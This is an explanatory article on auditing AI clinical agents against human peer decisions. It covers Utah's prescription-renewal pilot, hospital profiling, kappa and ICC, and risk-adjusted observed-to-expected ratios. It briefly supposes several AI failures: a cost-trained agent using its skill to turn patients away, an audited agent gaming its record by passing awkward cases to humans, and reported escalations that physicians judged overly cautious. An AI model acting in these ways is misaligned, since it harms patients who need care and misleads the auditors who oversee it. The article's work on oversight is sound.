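# Using Human Decisions as a Baseline for Auditing an AI Agent's Judgment

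## What does it mean to audit an AI agent against human peers?

An audit against human peers compares an AI agent's decisions with those human professionals make on similar cases. An agent is an AI system that makes or carries out decisions in a task rather than only answering questions. Medicine already has a few such agents. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has run one in Utah that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. Its list includes 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, as Perrone explains in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), and Utah waived its own rules for a 12-month trial. The company in turn agreed to benchmark its agent against "established clinical standards and physician decision-making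 patterns" (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026).

Doctors have been measured this way for decades. Medicine calls the practice profiling, which means comparing one clinician's or hospital's decisions or results with those of peers. Normand and Shahian (2007), in *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling*, define it as a comparison with "a normative or community standard". An audit against peers uses a community standard, which comes from what other practitioners actually do, rather than a normative standard, which a guideline can supply.

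Suppose an agent in primary care refers 13% of its patients to a specialist, about a quarter fewer than the 17.5% that human clinicians refer. These percentages alone don't show whether the agent is overlooking disease or sparing patients pointless appointments.

### Peers in place of an answer key

Some clinical decisions can be checked against an answer in the patient's record. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI systems, replays hospital records from admission onwards, releases each piece of evidence when a clinician could have known it, and uses the documented final diagnosis as its reference. The record has no comparable answer for whether a patient should have been referred. If the specialist finds nothing, the referral may still have been sensible given what the clinician knew. If a patient isn't referred, nobody learns what a specialist would have found.

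One expert's judgment isn't enough of a baseline, because experts disagree. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians the same 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. In 24 of the 50, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same recommendation. The researchers wrote the cases to put medical values in conflict, so doctors should disagree less in everyday practice.

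It still divides them, though. Renewing a prescription is about as routine as medicine gets, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives figures for the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed 91% of the time. Where the first physician asked for more information, a second one looked at the case, and usually thought the request unnecessary. If a renewal counts as sound when either physician accepted it, agreement rises to 97%. The six points in between are disagreements among doctors. An auditor who had asked only the first doctor would have charged all of them to the agent. (The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, which is a reason to be careful with both figures.)

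This matters when a regulator sets a minimum agreement rate. Utah has since made an agreement with a second company, Legion, whose agent renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the agent to agree with a physician on more than 98% of Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. If the doctors who review Legion's cases disagree with each other as often as Doctronic's reviewers did, a competent physician would also fail to meet those requirements.

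A human baseline is the distribution of decisions that a defined group of people, the peer group, make on a defined set of cases. If 24 of 25 physicians would refer a certain patient and the agent does not, the agent's decision deserves review. If the physicians split 13 to 12, the right decision is an open question, and marking the agent wrong for choosing either side would be arbitrary. An auditor with only one expert's answer can't tell these situations apart. The spread among peers also matters when judging rates. A referral rate of 13% is unremarkable if individual clinicians range from 8% to 30%, but odd if they all fall between 16% and 19%.

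### Four explanations of a gap

Once the auditor has a baseline and the agent departs from it, there are four ways the gap could have come about:

1. Chance. The agent decides as its peers do, and the count happened to come out low.
2. A different case mix, meaning a different make-up of the cases that reach the decision-maker. The agent's patients needed fewer referrals.
3. Better judgment. The agent is right to refer fewer people than its peers do.
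4. Misalignment or plain error. The agent leaves people without care they need, because it pursues the wrong thing or because it is bad at the job.

Chance can move an observed rate further from the true rate than people expect. A clinician whose true referral rate is 17.5% will refer 13 or fewer out of 100 patients about one time in seven. Normand and Shahian show the same effect in data from the 13 Massachusetts hospitals that performed coronary bypass surgery in 2002, where the average death rate within 30 days was 2.19%. One new programme had no deaths among its 26 patients, but a programme of that size with the average death rate would have no deaths 56% of the time.

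Another hospital in the same data lost 15 of 381 patients, when about eight would have died at the average rate. Luck is a poor explanation, since it would produce 15 or more deaths only about 2% of the time. But this hospital also operated on sicker people. The researchers expected a death rate of 2.94% for patients like its own, or about 11 deaths, so case mix explains a good part of the excess. An agent's patients may differ from a clinic's in much the same way, and a later section adjusts the referral figures for this.

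An AI agent may disagree with its human peers because its judgment is better, a possibility that a naive audit overlooks. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a kidney allocation system that allows for this. The system learns its recommendations from past human decisions, and an auditing component checks each one against the medical literature. The component can keep the recommendation, propose the opposite action where research supports it, or ask for human review. Doctronic's proposal to Utah includes a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the agent's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81%. Experts who reviewed the mismatches judged the agent superior in 36.1% of them, so some of the disagreements were improvements but most were not.

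The Utah pilot has produced possible examples of the fourth explanation. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports 13 renewals that reviewers flagged for safety concerns and in which both physicians disagreed with the agent. Disagreement from two physicians is much stronger evidence than disagreement from one, but someone still has to read the 13 files to find out why they disagreed.

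Several explanations can be true at once, and they call for different kinds of work. Chance and case mix are statistical problems with well-developed tools, such as shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate towards the group average. If the gap remains after an auditor has used those tools, the agent does decide differently from its peers on comparable patients. But an excellent agent and a dangerous one could both refer 13% of patients. To tell them apart, the auditor needs evidence beyond the referral rate, such as what happened to the patients or which considerations influenced the agent's decisions.

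### Skill, priorities and misalignment

A misaligned agent pursues aims, or uses priorities, that the people it serves would reject if they understood them, while an incompetent agent fails at aims that everyone accepts. If an insurer trained the referring agent partly on cost, for example, the agent might learn to keep patients away from specialists. It might read symptoms very well and use that skill to work out which patients it could turn away without trouble. An incompetent agent would miss patients because it misread a photograph or overlooked a drug interaction. Both agents could end up at 13%, but they need different repairs, since better medical training would help the incompetent agent and make the misaligned one more effective at cutting costs.

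An agent can have different priorities from its human peers without being misaligned. Anyone who refers patients weighs the harm of a missed disease against the cost and worry of an unneeded appointment. Two clinicians can agree that a patient has a 3% chance of something serious and still decide differently, because one of them minds a missed case more. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic's agent escalated 28% of requests to a human, and that reviewing physicians thought 31% of those escalations were "overly cautious". The company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said it could "tune the system" to approve more. Moving the threshold this way would change how much delay the company accepts to avoid a bad prescription renewal, but it wouldn't improve the agent's medical knowledge. Some of the caution may still come from weak skill, since an agent that can't tell a safe renewal from a risky one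 has to escalate both.

Chandak and colleagues built their test, VALUEPRISM, to measure priorities apart from skill. Both options in every case are medically reasonable, so gaps in knowledge should not drive the choice. Each option carries a tag for whether it promotes, violates or leaves alone four values: autonomy (the patient's wishes), beneficence (the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. In one case, holding a psychiatric patient against their will promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence and violates autonomy and justice. The researchers score the tags +1, −1 and 0, take the difference Δ between the two options on each value, and fit

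log-odds of choosing option 1 = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

to a decision-maker's choices. A large w_A belongs to someone who tends to follow the patient's wishes even at the expense of the other values.

The weights are only as reliable as the tags, which are themselves judgments. When eight physicians retagged the cases, pairs of them agreed 59% of the time. The method still improves on comparing overall rates, because it lets an auditor examine which values an agent gives up for which others. Unusual priorities alone don't establish that an agent is misaligned. Of the 25 physicians, 11 had weights that differed detectably from an equal weighting of the four values, and nobody would call them misaligned for that. A panel of doctors can only partly show whether the people an agent serves would reject its priorities.

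### From hospital report cards to individual doctors

Doctors and hospitals learned most of this through public mistakes. Profiling is an old idea. In the nineteenth century, Florence Nightingale compared death rates among London hospitals. She noted that patients' condition on admission affected the rates, and that some hospitals discharged dying patients so that the deaths occurred elsewhere. Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon, opened his own hospital in 1911, kept meticulous records of his results and pressed other hospitals to publish theirs. The campaign contributed to his resignation from Massachusetts General Hospital.

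Large-scale public profiling of American hospitals began in 1986, when the federal agency that ran Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, released death rates for 17 groups of diagnoses and procedures. As Normand and Shahian describe, the agency used insurance records to estimate each patient's probability of dying, averaged those probabilities within each hospital, and compared the average with the hospital's actual death rate. It flagged any hospital whose actual rate exceeded the estimate by more than 1.645 standard errors. That rule flags about one in twenty perfectly average hospitals by chance. The insurance records also held too little information about how ill the patients were, and one of the institutions with high death rates was a hospice. The agency suspended the public release in 1994.

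Meanwhile, heart surgeons had started to collect better data. In New York, researchers found that unadjusted death rates after open-heart surgery in the first half of 1989 ranged from 2.2% to 14.3% across hospitals. The state's Department of Health published risk-adjusted rates for hospitals in 1990, according to *Public Reporting of Cardiac Data*. NBER's *Medical Report Cards and Hospital Quality* describes how the state compares each hospital's deaths with the number expected for its patients. Every 12 to 18 months, the state names the hospitals that did statistically significantly better or worse than average.

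After New York introduced its report cards, deaths fell about as much there as in northern New England and Massachusetts, which had no public report cards. The cards did change behaviour, though. In a survey of Pennsylvania heart surgeons, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. A hospital could also improve its figures by recording more prior illness, or by adding a trivial second procedure that moved an operation out of the published category. Similarly, an agent under audit could make its record on the cases it keeps look excellent by passing every awkward case to a human.

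Profiling then became routine for individual doctors. Q-Centrix's *Leveraging Clinical Data for OPPE and FPPE* reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, created standards for evaluating individual practitioners in 2008. Hospitals must carry out the ongoing evaluations more than once a year, according to the medical reference StatPearls. One doctor has far fewer cases than a hospital, so chance affects the result more.

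### Two designs, and what carries over to agents

In a same-case comparison, people and the agent decide the same cases, as in VALUEPRISM. Differences in the cases therefore can't explain differences in the decisions. The auditor can also see which cases they disagree on. Comparing only referral rates could miss this disagreement, because people and the agent could refer entirely different patients at the same rate. The drawback is that the cases are often written vignettes, and people may decide differently in a survey than when treating a patient.

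A records comparison uses the cases each decision-maker happened to receive in practice. Hospital report cards work this way, and so does the comparison of 13% with 17.5%. The decisions are real and there may be thousands of them, but each decision-maker sees different patients, so the result depends heavily on how the analysis adjusts for those differences.

Researchers have already run same-case comparisons on language models, but the records comparison applies to agents only by analogy. Statisticians developed its methods on hospitals and surgeons and have not yet tested whether those methods can distinguish good AI agents from bad ones. Utah's agreement with Doctronic uses benchmarks such as approval rates, agreement with reviewing physicians and escalation rates, but it does not correct them for case mix, so it does not attempt a records comparison.

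Normand and Shahian found that, even for hospitals, few studies had checked adjusted death rates against an independent assessment of quality. In one that did, assessors who visited Veterans Affairs hospitals found differences in surgical care that matched the differences in adjusted death rates. A similar test for agents would give clinicians cases from agents whose referral rates stand out after adjustment, mixed with cases from other agents. The clinicians wouldn't know which agents had stood out, and the test would be whether they judged those agents' decisions to be worse.

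There are also two reasons to expect the analogy to fit imperfectly. First, everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better, but neither a higher nor a lower referral rate is better in itself. Second, the usual models treat a hospital as one draw from a population of hospitals whose quirks roughly even out across a region. An agent's quirks don't even out because, as Chandak and colleagues point out, a single model deployed unchecked would spread its particular values to patients at scale.

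## Whose decisions should form the baseline, and how are they measured?

A human baseline depends on which peers the agent is compared with, where they work and the conditions in which they decide. The auditor has to choose these before computing anything, and the choice can make an ordinary agent look like an outlier.

Antibiotic prescribing for coughs and sore throats shows how the choice of baseline can change an audit's result. Domen, Aabenhus and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of a GP's perception of a patient request for antibiotics*, analysed 4,982 such consultations from general practices in 18 European countries. The GPs prescribed an antibiotic to about 30% of patients overall, but to 18% in Belgium and 54% in Ireland. Suppose an agent sees 240 of these patients and prescribes antibiotics to 72, which matches the overall rate. Belgian GPs would have prescribed to about 43 of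 the 240, so in Belgium the agent seems to overprescribe heavily. Irish GPs would have prescribed to about 130, so in Ireland it seems to withhold antibiotics from nearly half the people who would normally get them. Chance would seldom move any of these counts by more than about 15.

The Belgian and Irish patients were different. Irish GPs thought 27% of their patients wanted an antibiotic, while Belgian GPs thought only 6% did. Belgium and Ireland also contributed just six practices each, so their national averages are rough.

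Peer groups can differ widely within one city too. *Help-seeking and antibiotic prescribing for acute cough* reports that in Hong Kong, private clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 17.4% of consultations for cough and public ones in 1.6%. An agent with a rate of 17% would look typical compared with private clinicians but would appear to overprescribe severely compared with public ones.

If an agent takes over work from Belgian GPs, its natural peers are Belgian GPs, because its patients would otherwise see them. A second baseline from elsewhere is still useful, because comparing the agent only with its peers can't reveal an error that the whole peer group shares. An Irish auditor with only Irish peers would pass an agent that prescribed to 54% of patients, even though most of these infections clear up by themselves.

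### Average practitioners, specialists or the best

Average practitioners are the right baseline for testing whether the agent does the job about as well as people do now. Specialists know more, but they also have their own habits. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 14 studies of inconsistent medical decisions. In one, surgeons were more certain of their breast cancer diagnoses than other doctors were, and less likely to order tests to see whether the cancer had spread. An agent that ordered as many tests as the other doctors would look overcautious compared with the surgeons, even if the surgeons were ordering too few.

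The best performers are an attractive baseline for anyone who wants agents to improve on current practice, but they can be hard to identify. Death rates give at least a rough ranking of heart surgeons, whereas nobody knows which GPs refer best, because there are no known correct answers to compare their referrals with. An auditor could pick senior or well-known doctors instead, but they may not be the best.

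### What clinicians do and what they say

Doctors' answers in a survey such as VALUEPRISM can differ from what they do in practice, for reasons they don't mention. Domen and colleagues found that a GP's odds of prescribing were more than four times as high when the GP thought the patient wanted an antibiotic, even after accounting for severity, fever, age and other features of the case. Earlier research suggests that GPs are often unaware of this influence. A written case would leave it out unless the patient in the case seemed to want an antibiotic. An agent that ignored what patients seemed to want might match doctors' survey answers but appear to underprescribe when compared with their prescribing records.

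Experts' decisions are a more dependable baseline than the rules they say they follow. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals and later described their criteria in a questionnaire. The researchers tried to make a language model score like each expert. Adding an expert's stated criteria to basic facts about their background made the match worse for seven of the nine and better for only one. For one expert, the share of scores the model matched fell from about 32% to 18%. The model was small, and the editing method may have handled long descriptions badly, so the experts' poor self-knowledge isn't the only possible explanation. Still, an auditor who wants to know how doctors refer patients should look at their referrals before reading their accounts of how they refer.

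Survey answers can show what doctors think is right when nobody is pressing them, so a survey may be the better baseline for checking whether doctors would endorse an agent's decisions. Records are better for checking whether the agent's decisions match current practice.

### With or without AI help

Peers who use AI are no longer independent of the agent, and this is already a practical problem. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite a survey of more than 1,000 physicians in which 45% used the AI tool OpenEvidence for clinical questions and 15.6% used ChatGPT.

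AI help changes decisions, though not always for the better. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In another, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on managing patients but took longer. In a 2026 trial, diagnosis improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the doctor. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), the accuracy of clinicians' treatment decisions fell to 50% when they saw inaccurate AI predictions. Withholding those predictions raised it to 55%, but the clinicians still had a higher false negative rate than clinicians who worked alone.

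If the peers consult a model similar to the one inside the agent, the peers and the agent may make the same mistake, and the audit will count it as agreement. Unaided clinicians are therefore better peers for testing the agent's judgment, while clinicians with their usual tools are better for finding out what patients would lose or gain if the agent replaced their clinicians.

### Measuring agreement

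The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two people make the same decision. It makes people's judgments look more consistent than they are when one decision is much more common than the other. Two clinicians who each refer 17.5% of their patients would agree on 71% of cases even if both picked the patients at random, mostly because there would be many patients whom neither referred.

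Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person makes each decision, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two clinicians agree on 90% of patients, kappa is (0.90 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.65.

Kappa can be misleading for rare decisions. Two doctors who each send 2% of patients to hospital would agree on 96% of patients by chance, so if they agree on 97%, their kappa is only 0.23. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025), which proposes monitoring AI systems through experts' responses to them, therefore recommends reporting the observed agreement next to kappa. When the options have an order, such as routine, soon and urgent, a weighted kappa counts a disagreement between adjacent options as smaller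 than one between options further apart.

To interpret either figure for an agent, the auditor needs to know how a competent person would score. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) provides this comparison for an automated grader of medical answers. Three physicians were each compared with a reference based on the other two, and they agreed with it on an average of 92.3% of judgments (kappa 0.81). The automated grader agreed with the majority of all three on 94.5% (kappa 0.86). The grader's small lead shouldn't count for much, because the references differed slightly. When the researchers scored a physician, a fourth physician settled any split between the other two. But the result places the grader within the range of human graders.

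For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of all the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the cases:

ICC = V_case / (V_case + V_rater + V_rest)

Here V_case is the variance between cases, V_rater is the variance between the raters' average scores, and V_rest is the remaining variance. An ordinary correlation doesn't detect that one rater is stricter than another. As Tempest-Walters points out, if one set of scores is one level higher than another on every case, the correlation is 1.0 even though the scores never match. This version of the ICC falls because V_rater goes up. However, it also depends on how much the cases vary. If all the patients are much alike, V_case is small, and the ICC will be low even for raters who never differ by more than a point.

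None of these statistics tells the auditor who is stricter, or which patients people disagree about. For that, the auditor needs the individual decisions.

### Three parts of human disagreement

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein offer a way to sort those decisions in their book *Noise* (2021). They divide the disagreement among professionals into parts:

- Level noise is a stable difference in strictness. One doctor refers more patients than another across the board.
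- Stable pattern noise is a lasting difference in how people read particular cases. Dlugos and colleagues imagine a doctor who always sends farmers with chest pain for an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, because he once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer.
- Occasion noise is day-to-day inconsistency. The same doctor, running late at the end of a clinic, tells a patient with chest pain that he has strained a muscle.

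An auditor can estimate how strict each doctor is from the doctor's average over the same set of cases. Distinguishing a doctor's consistent judgment of a case from one that varies by occasion is harder, because the auditor has to give the same doctor the same case twice. One study in the review did this with surgeons. In 12 of 19 test cases, at least a fifth of the responses changed the second time. Fewer than a tenth changed in only two cases.

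The largest recent attempt at such a split uses HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers from language models. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on whether a response met a written criterion. At least one physician dissented in 22.5% of cases. Differences in physicians' overall strictness explained 2.4% of the variance in the judgments, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

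The researchers interpret the whole residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise. This overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the individual response, so the residual also includes real differences in quality between responses. The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. For yes-or-no judgments, the variance due to disagreement is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree. That rate is about 22%, so disagreement accounts for about 0.11 of the total variance of 0.18, or around 60%. Differences in strictness are still a tiny part of this. We can't tell how much of the rest comes from stable differences in how physicians read cases and how much from day-to-day variation, because no physician judged the same case twice.

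Some of the disagreement came from how the cases were written. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain but the prompt was clear. An auditor who writes cases for a human baseline can therefore avoid some disagreement by including the facts a doctor would ask for, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

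Psychiatrists in another study differed a great deal in strictness. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 language model responses to people with mental health problems. They rated each response on eight qualities, using five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to agree on what the scores meant. Their agreement (ICC) ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor.

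Psychiatrist A tended to score responses higher than psychiatrist C did, giving the higher score in 52% of comparisons and the lower in only 15%. The gap was widest on whether the response respected the limits of what an AI should do. When A gave a 4 on this quality, C gave the same response a 2 in 96% of cases. In interviews, C explained that a high score required the response to remind users explicitly that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't pretend to be therapy. Averaging over more responses wouldn't remove this difference, because random error couldn't have produced it.

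Strictness mattered much more here than in HealthBench, partly because the tasks were different. A yes or no on a specific criterion leaves less room for personal standards than a score from 1 to 5 for empathy. The researchers also chose the three psychiatrists to differ in specialty and outlook, so the study can show that principled disagreement exists but not how common it is among psychiatrists. An auditor has to measure each part of the disagreement in the task the agent will do, because sizes can differ between tasks.

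### Which disagreement should a baseline keep?

*Noise* treats all three parts as unwanted, and Dlugos and colleagues say patients should get consistent care no matter whom they see or when. For an audit, this view seems right about occasion noise but too broad for the other two parts.

Doctors would not defend a decision that changed because the clinic was running late. Leaving this inconsistency in the baseline also widens the range of human decisions, so a careless agent's decisions are more likely to look normal. By having doctors decide some cases twice, an auditor can reduce the inconsistency, or at least estimate its size and allow for it.

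The baseline should keep differences in strictness, as a range, when they reflect how people weigh a missed disease against an unneeded appointment. Some differences have other causes. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who refers a heart-failure patient to a cardiologist instead of starting a drug that guidelines recommend. If the doctor's organisation is paid for each visit, the referral earns it money. A baseline drawn from such practices would reflect the payment system as well as the doctors' preferences, and an agent that ignored the fees would look like an outlier.

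Stable readings of particular cases are the hardest to judge, because an auditor can't tell from the numbers alone whether a reading reflects a superstition about farmers or a considered view of what an AI should say to a suicidal patient. Someone has to ask the doctor for the reason and see whether colleagues find it defensible. Interviewing everyone would be expensive, but the auditor only needs to do it for cases that split the peer group. Where both sides have a good reason, the baseline should record both. On respecting an AI's limits, psychiatrist A's average score was 3.8 and psychiatrist C's was 2.1. An agent that aimed for the midpoint, about 3, would match neither psychiatrist's standard.

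Running an agent many times doesn't produce many separate decision-makers. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a language model gave nearly the same judgments each time, even at a setting that researchers often assume will make its answers vary as people's do. The paper concludes that repeated runs show noise around one fixed judgment, while people differ because they interpret things differently. A model can still have stable quirks. *Machine individuality* (2026) made a similar distinction in language models' ratings of words, and found that the models differed in how they rated particular words as well as in their general tendency to rate high or low. A thousand runs therefore measure one decision-maker precisely, and the auditor can then place its typical decision within the spread of human ones.

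### What researchers report about their human participants

Most published benchmarks have no human baseline, so they would be no use for this kind of audit. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 146 papers with a human baseline and 305 without.

Reports that include a human baseline often leave out who took part and how. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 101 reports that introduced tests in which models answer questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and about 28 more gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit for participants, and only one gave the screen resolution.

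Kang and colleagues then showed how much those details matter by giving 960 questions to 153 people under different conditions. In the main online experiment, people answered 66.9% correctly when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 did better than the people who had only a glimpse, but only 6 beat those who had time to search. A reader told only that a model "outperforms humans" can't tell which of these groups it was compared with. Clinical decisions probably depend on time too, since a GP with ten minutes may refer patients they wouldn't refer if they had half an hour.

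In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers should also report the human results with a measure of uncertainty, any differences between the human and AI versions of the test, the time allowed and the resources available. For full credit, they must also say how they motivated participants and how long people actually spent on a typical question. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. If people grade the answers, developers should also report how well the graders agreed.

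*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three spring 2025 reports on leading models with the STREAM standard and found noticeable gaps. A clinical audit would need to report a few more facts than STREAM requires, above all the country, the year, how the clinicians were paid and whether they had used AI.

### Overrides as a cheap baseline

A proper panel of clinicians costs money, and many hospitals already have override logs, which seem like a substitute. When a clinician does something other than what the software recommends, the system can log an override. These logs are collected automatically, cover real patients, and record decisions by the people responsible for them.

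Override rates are hard to interpret, though. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. The researchers, who work at the health company Altitude, sort overrides into five kinds:

| Kind of override | What happened |
|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knew something about the patient that the system did not |
| Judgment | The clinician had the same information and disagreed |
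| Workflow | The clinician agreed but lacked the time, staff or tools to act |
| Protocol | A local rule required something else |
| Capability | The clinician lacked the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation |

Only judgment overrides are straightforward evidence that peers would decide differently on the same facts. Context overrides suggest that data was missing, and the other kinds are weak evidence of whether the recommendation was right. Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so someone has to infer the kind from patterns in the log. The scheme is a proposal, and the company has not yet reported tests of it.

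Acceptances can mislead as well. Singh and colleagues imagine a young clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought. Her acceptances look like agreement, but she would probably have accepted a bad recommendation too. Tempest-Walters proposes a monitoring scheme in which the interface flags doubtful outputs for expert review and records an acceptance unless the expert contests the output. This scheme would count a tired reviewer who clicks through without checking the output as a peer who agrees.

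Even a conscientious reviewer sees the agent's answer before forming an opinion, and clinicians are less accurate when that answer is wrong. The 91% agreement in Doctronic's pilot has this weakness. One remedy is to hide the agent's answer in a random sample of cases until the clinician has decided. The auditor can then compare the agreement rate in that sample with the rate in the other cases to estimate how much the override log overstates agreement.

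## How can the agent's cases be made comparable with those of its human peers?

After choosing a peer group, an auditor still has to account for differences between the agent's patients and the clinicians' patients. If the agent refers 13% of its patients and the clinicians refer 17.5% of theirs, the gap may exist because the agent's patients need fewer referrals. Risk adjustment corrects for this by estimating how many of the agent's patients the clinicians would have referred.

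### From the peers' decisions to an expected count

Suppose the clinicians refer 5% of low-risk patients and 30% of high-risk patients. They see equal numbers of each, so their overall rate is 17.5%. The agent sees 800 low-risk and 200 high-risk patients, and refers 130 of the 1,000. The adjustment takes four steps.

1. Model the peers' decision. With two kinds of patient, the model is just the two rates, 5% and 30%. With more features, such as age, symptoms and past illness, an auditor would usually fit a logistic regression to the peers' decisions:

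   log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a peer refers a patient with features x₁, x₂ and so on. If the only feature is x₁, which is 1 for a high-risk patient and 0 otherwise, the fit produces b₀ = −2.94 and b₁ = 2.10, which give the same two rates.

2. Use the model to predict p for each of the agent's patients.

3. Add up the predictions. The sum is the expected count, E.

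4. Divide the observed count, O, by the expected count.

| | Peers' referral rate | Agent's patients | Expected referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 5% | 800 | 40 |
| High risk | 30% | 200 | 60 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 100 |

The observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) is 130 / 100 = 1.3. The agent that looked sparing refers 30% more patients than its peers would have referred from the same list. Its overall rate is low only because most of its patients are at low risk. (Whether luck could turn 100 referrals into 130 is a matter for the next section.)

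The model should be trained only on the peers' decisions. If the data also includes the agent's decisions, they pull the expected count towards the agent's actual count, and the ratio moves towards 1. This is a minor problem while agents handle a small share of the work, but it would become serious if they handled most of it.

The auditor also has to decide which features to include in the model. Symptoms and age belong there because they bear on what a patient needs. Including a feature that predicts the peers' decisions for some other reason makes their bad habits part of the standard for judging the agent. Suppose clinicians refer patients who need an interpreter less often because those appointments are hard to arrange. If the model includes language, it will predict fewer referrals for these patients, and an agent that ignores language will seem to refer too many of them.

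### Reading the ratio

Hospital report cards often turn the ratio back into a rate by multiplying it by the peers' overall rate. For the agent this gives 1.3 × 17.5%, or about 22.8%. It's tempting to read this as the rate the agent would have if it saw the clinicians' patients, but that is true only if the agent refers 30% more of both kinds of patient. Three agents could each refer 130 of the same 1,000 patients in quite different ways:

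| | Low-risk patients referred | High-risk patients referred | O/E | Rate if half the patients were high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 52 (6.5%) | 78 (39%) | 1.3 | 22.8% |
| Agent B | 70 (8.8%) | 60 (30%) | 1.3 | 19.4% |
| Agent C | 40 (5%) | 90 (45%) | 1.3 | 25.0% |

Agent B treats high-risk patients exactly as clinicians do but sends too many healthy people to specialists. Agent C treats healthy people as clinicians do but sends too many high-risk patients. Reporting only the overall ratio of 1.3 hides this difference, so an auditor should also report a separate ratio for each level of risk.

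This also means agents working in different places can't safely be ranked by their ratios. If agent B moved, with its habits unchanged, to a clinic with 200 low-risk and 800 high-risk patients, it would refer about 258 people against an expected 250, and its ratio would fall from 1.3 to 1.03. Each ratio fairly compares the agent with its peers on one set of patients, but the fall doesn't show that the agent's judgment improved.

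### What adjustment cannot fix

An auditor can test the model on some of the peers' cases that were held back when fitting it. Among patients to whom the model gives a 20% chance of referral, peers should have referred about 20%. This test catches a badly built model, but not an unrecorded difference between the agent's patients and the peers' patients.

Unrecorded severity can badly distort the comparison. Suppose 100 of the agent's 800 low-risk patients mention a worrying symptom for which the record has no field, and clinicians would refer 35% of such patients rather than the 5% expected for the low-risk group. The expected count rises by 100 × (0.35 − 0.05) = 30, to 130, and the ratio falls from 1.3 to 1, so the missing symptom would explain the whole excess. The agent's patients could just as easily be healthier than their records suggest, in which case the true ratio would be above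 1.3. Medicare's hospital death rates failed partly because insurance records contained little information about how ill patients were.

Collecting more data with the same field missing won't correct the error, because it only makes the wrong estimate more precise. But an auditor can calculate how common the missing symptom would have to be, and how strongly it would have to affect clinicians' decisions, to bring the ratio back to 1. Clinicians who read a sample of the agent's conversations can then judge whether that is plausible.

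Sometimes the information exists, but only the agent or only the human peer had it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes this problem with Doctronic's agent. The agent checks Surescripts, a national network that holds records of dispensed drugs. A doctor with the patient's full health record may also see recent laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses, reactions to a single dose, and a hospital's note that it stopped the drug. The memo calls the full health record "a clinical narrative" and the Surescripts record "a fill record".

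Suppose a patient's kidney function has fallen since the last prescription, and the doctor's records include the lab result but the agent never sees it. If the auditor includes kidney function in the model, the agent's judgment looks worse than it is. If the auditor leaves it out, the agent may match the average renewal rate while renewing drugs for the patients who should stop taking them. I would not call either choice an error, because they answer different questions. One is how well the agent decides with the information it has, and the other is what happens to patients when it replaces a doctor who has more.

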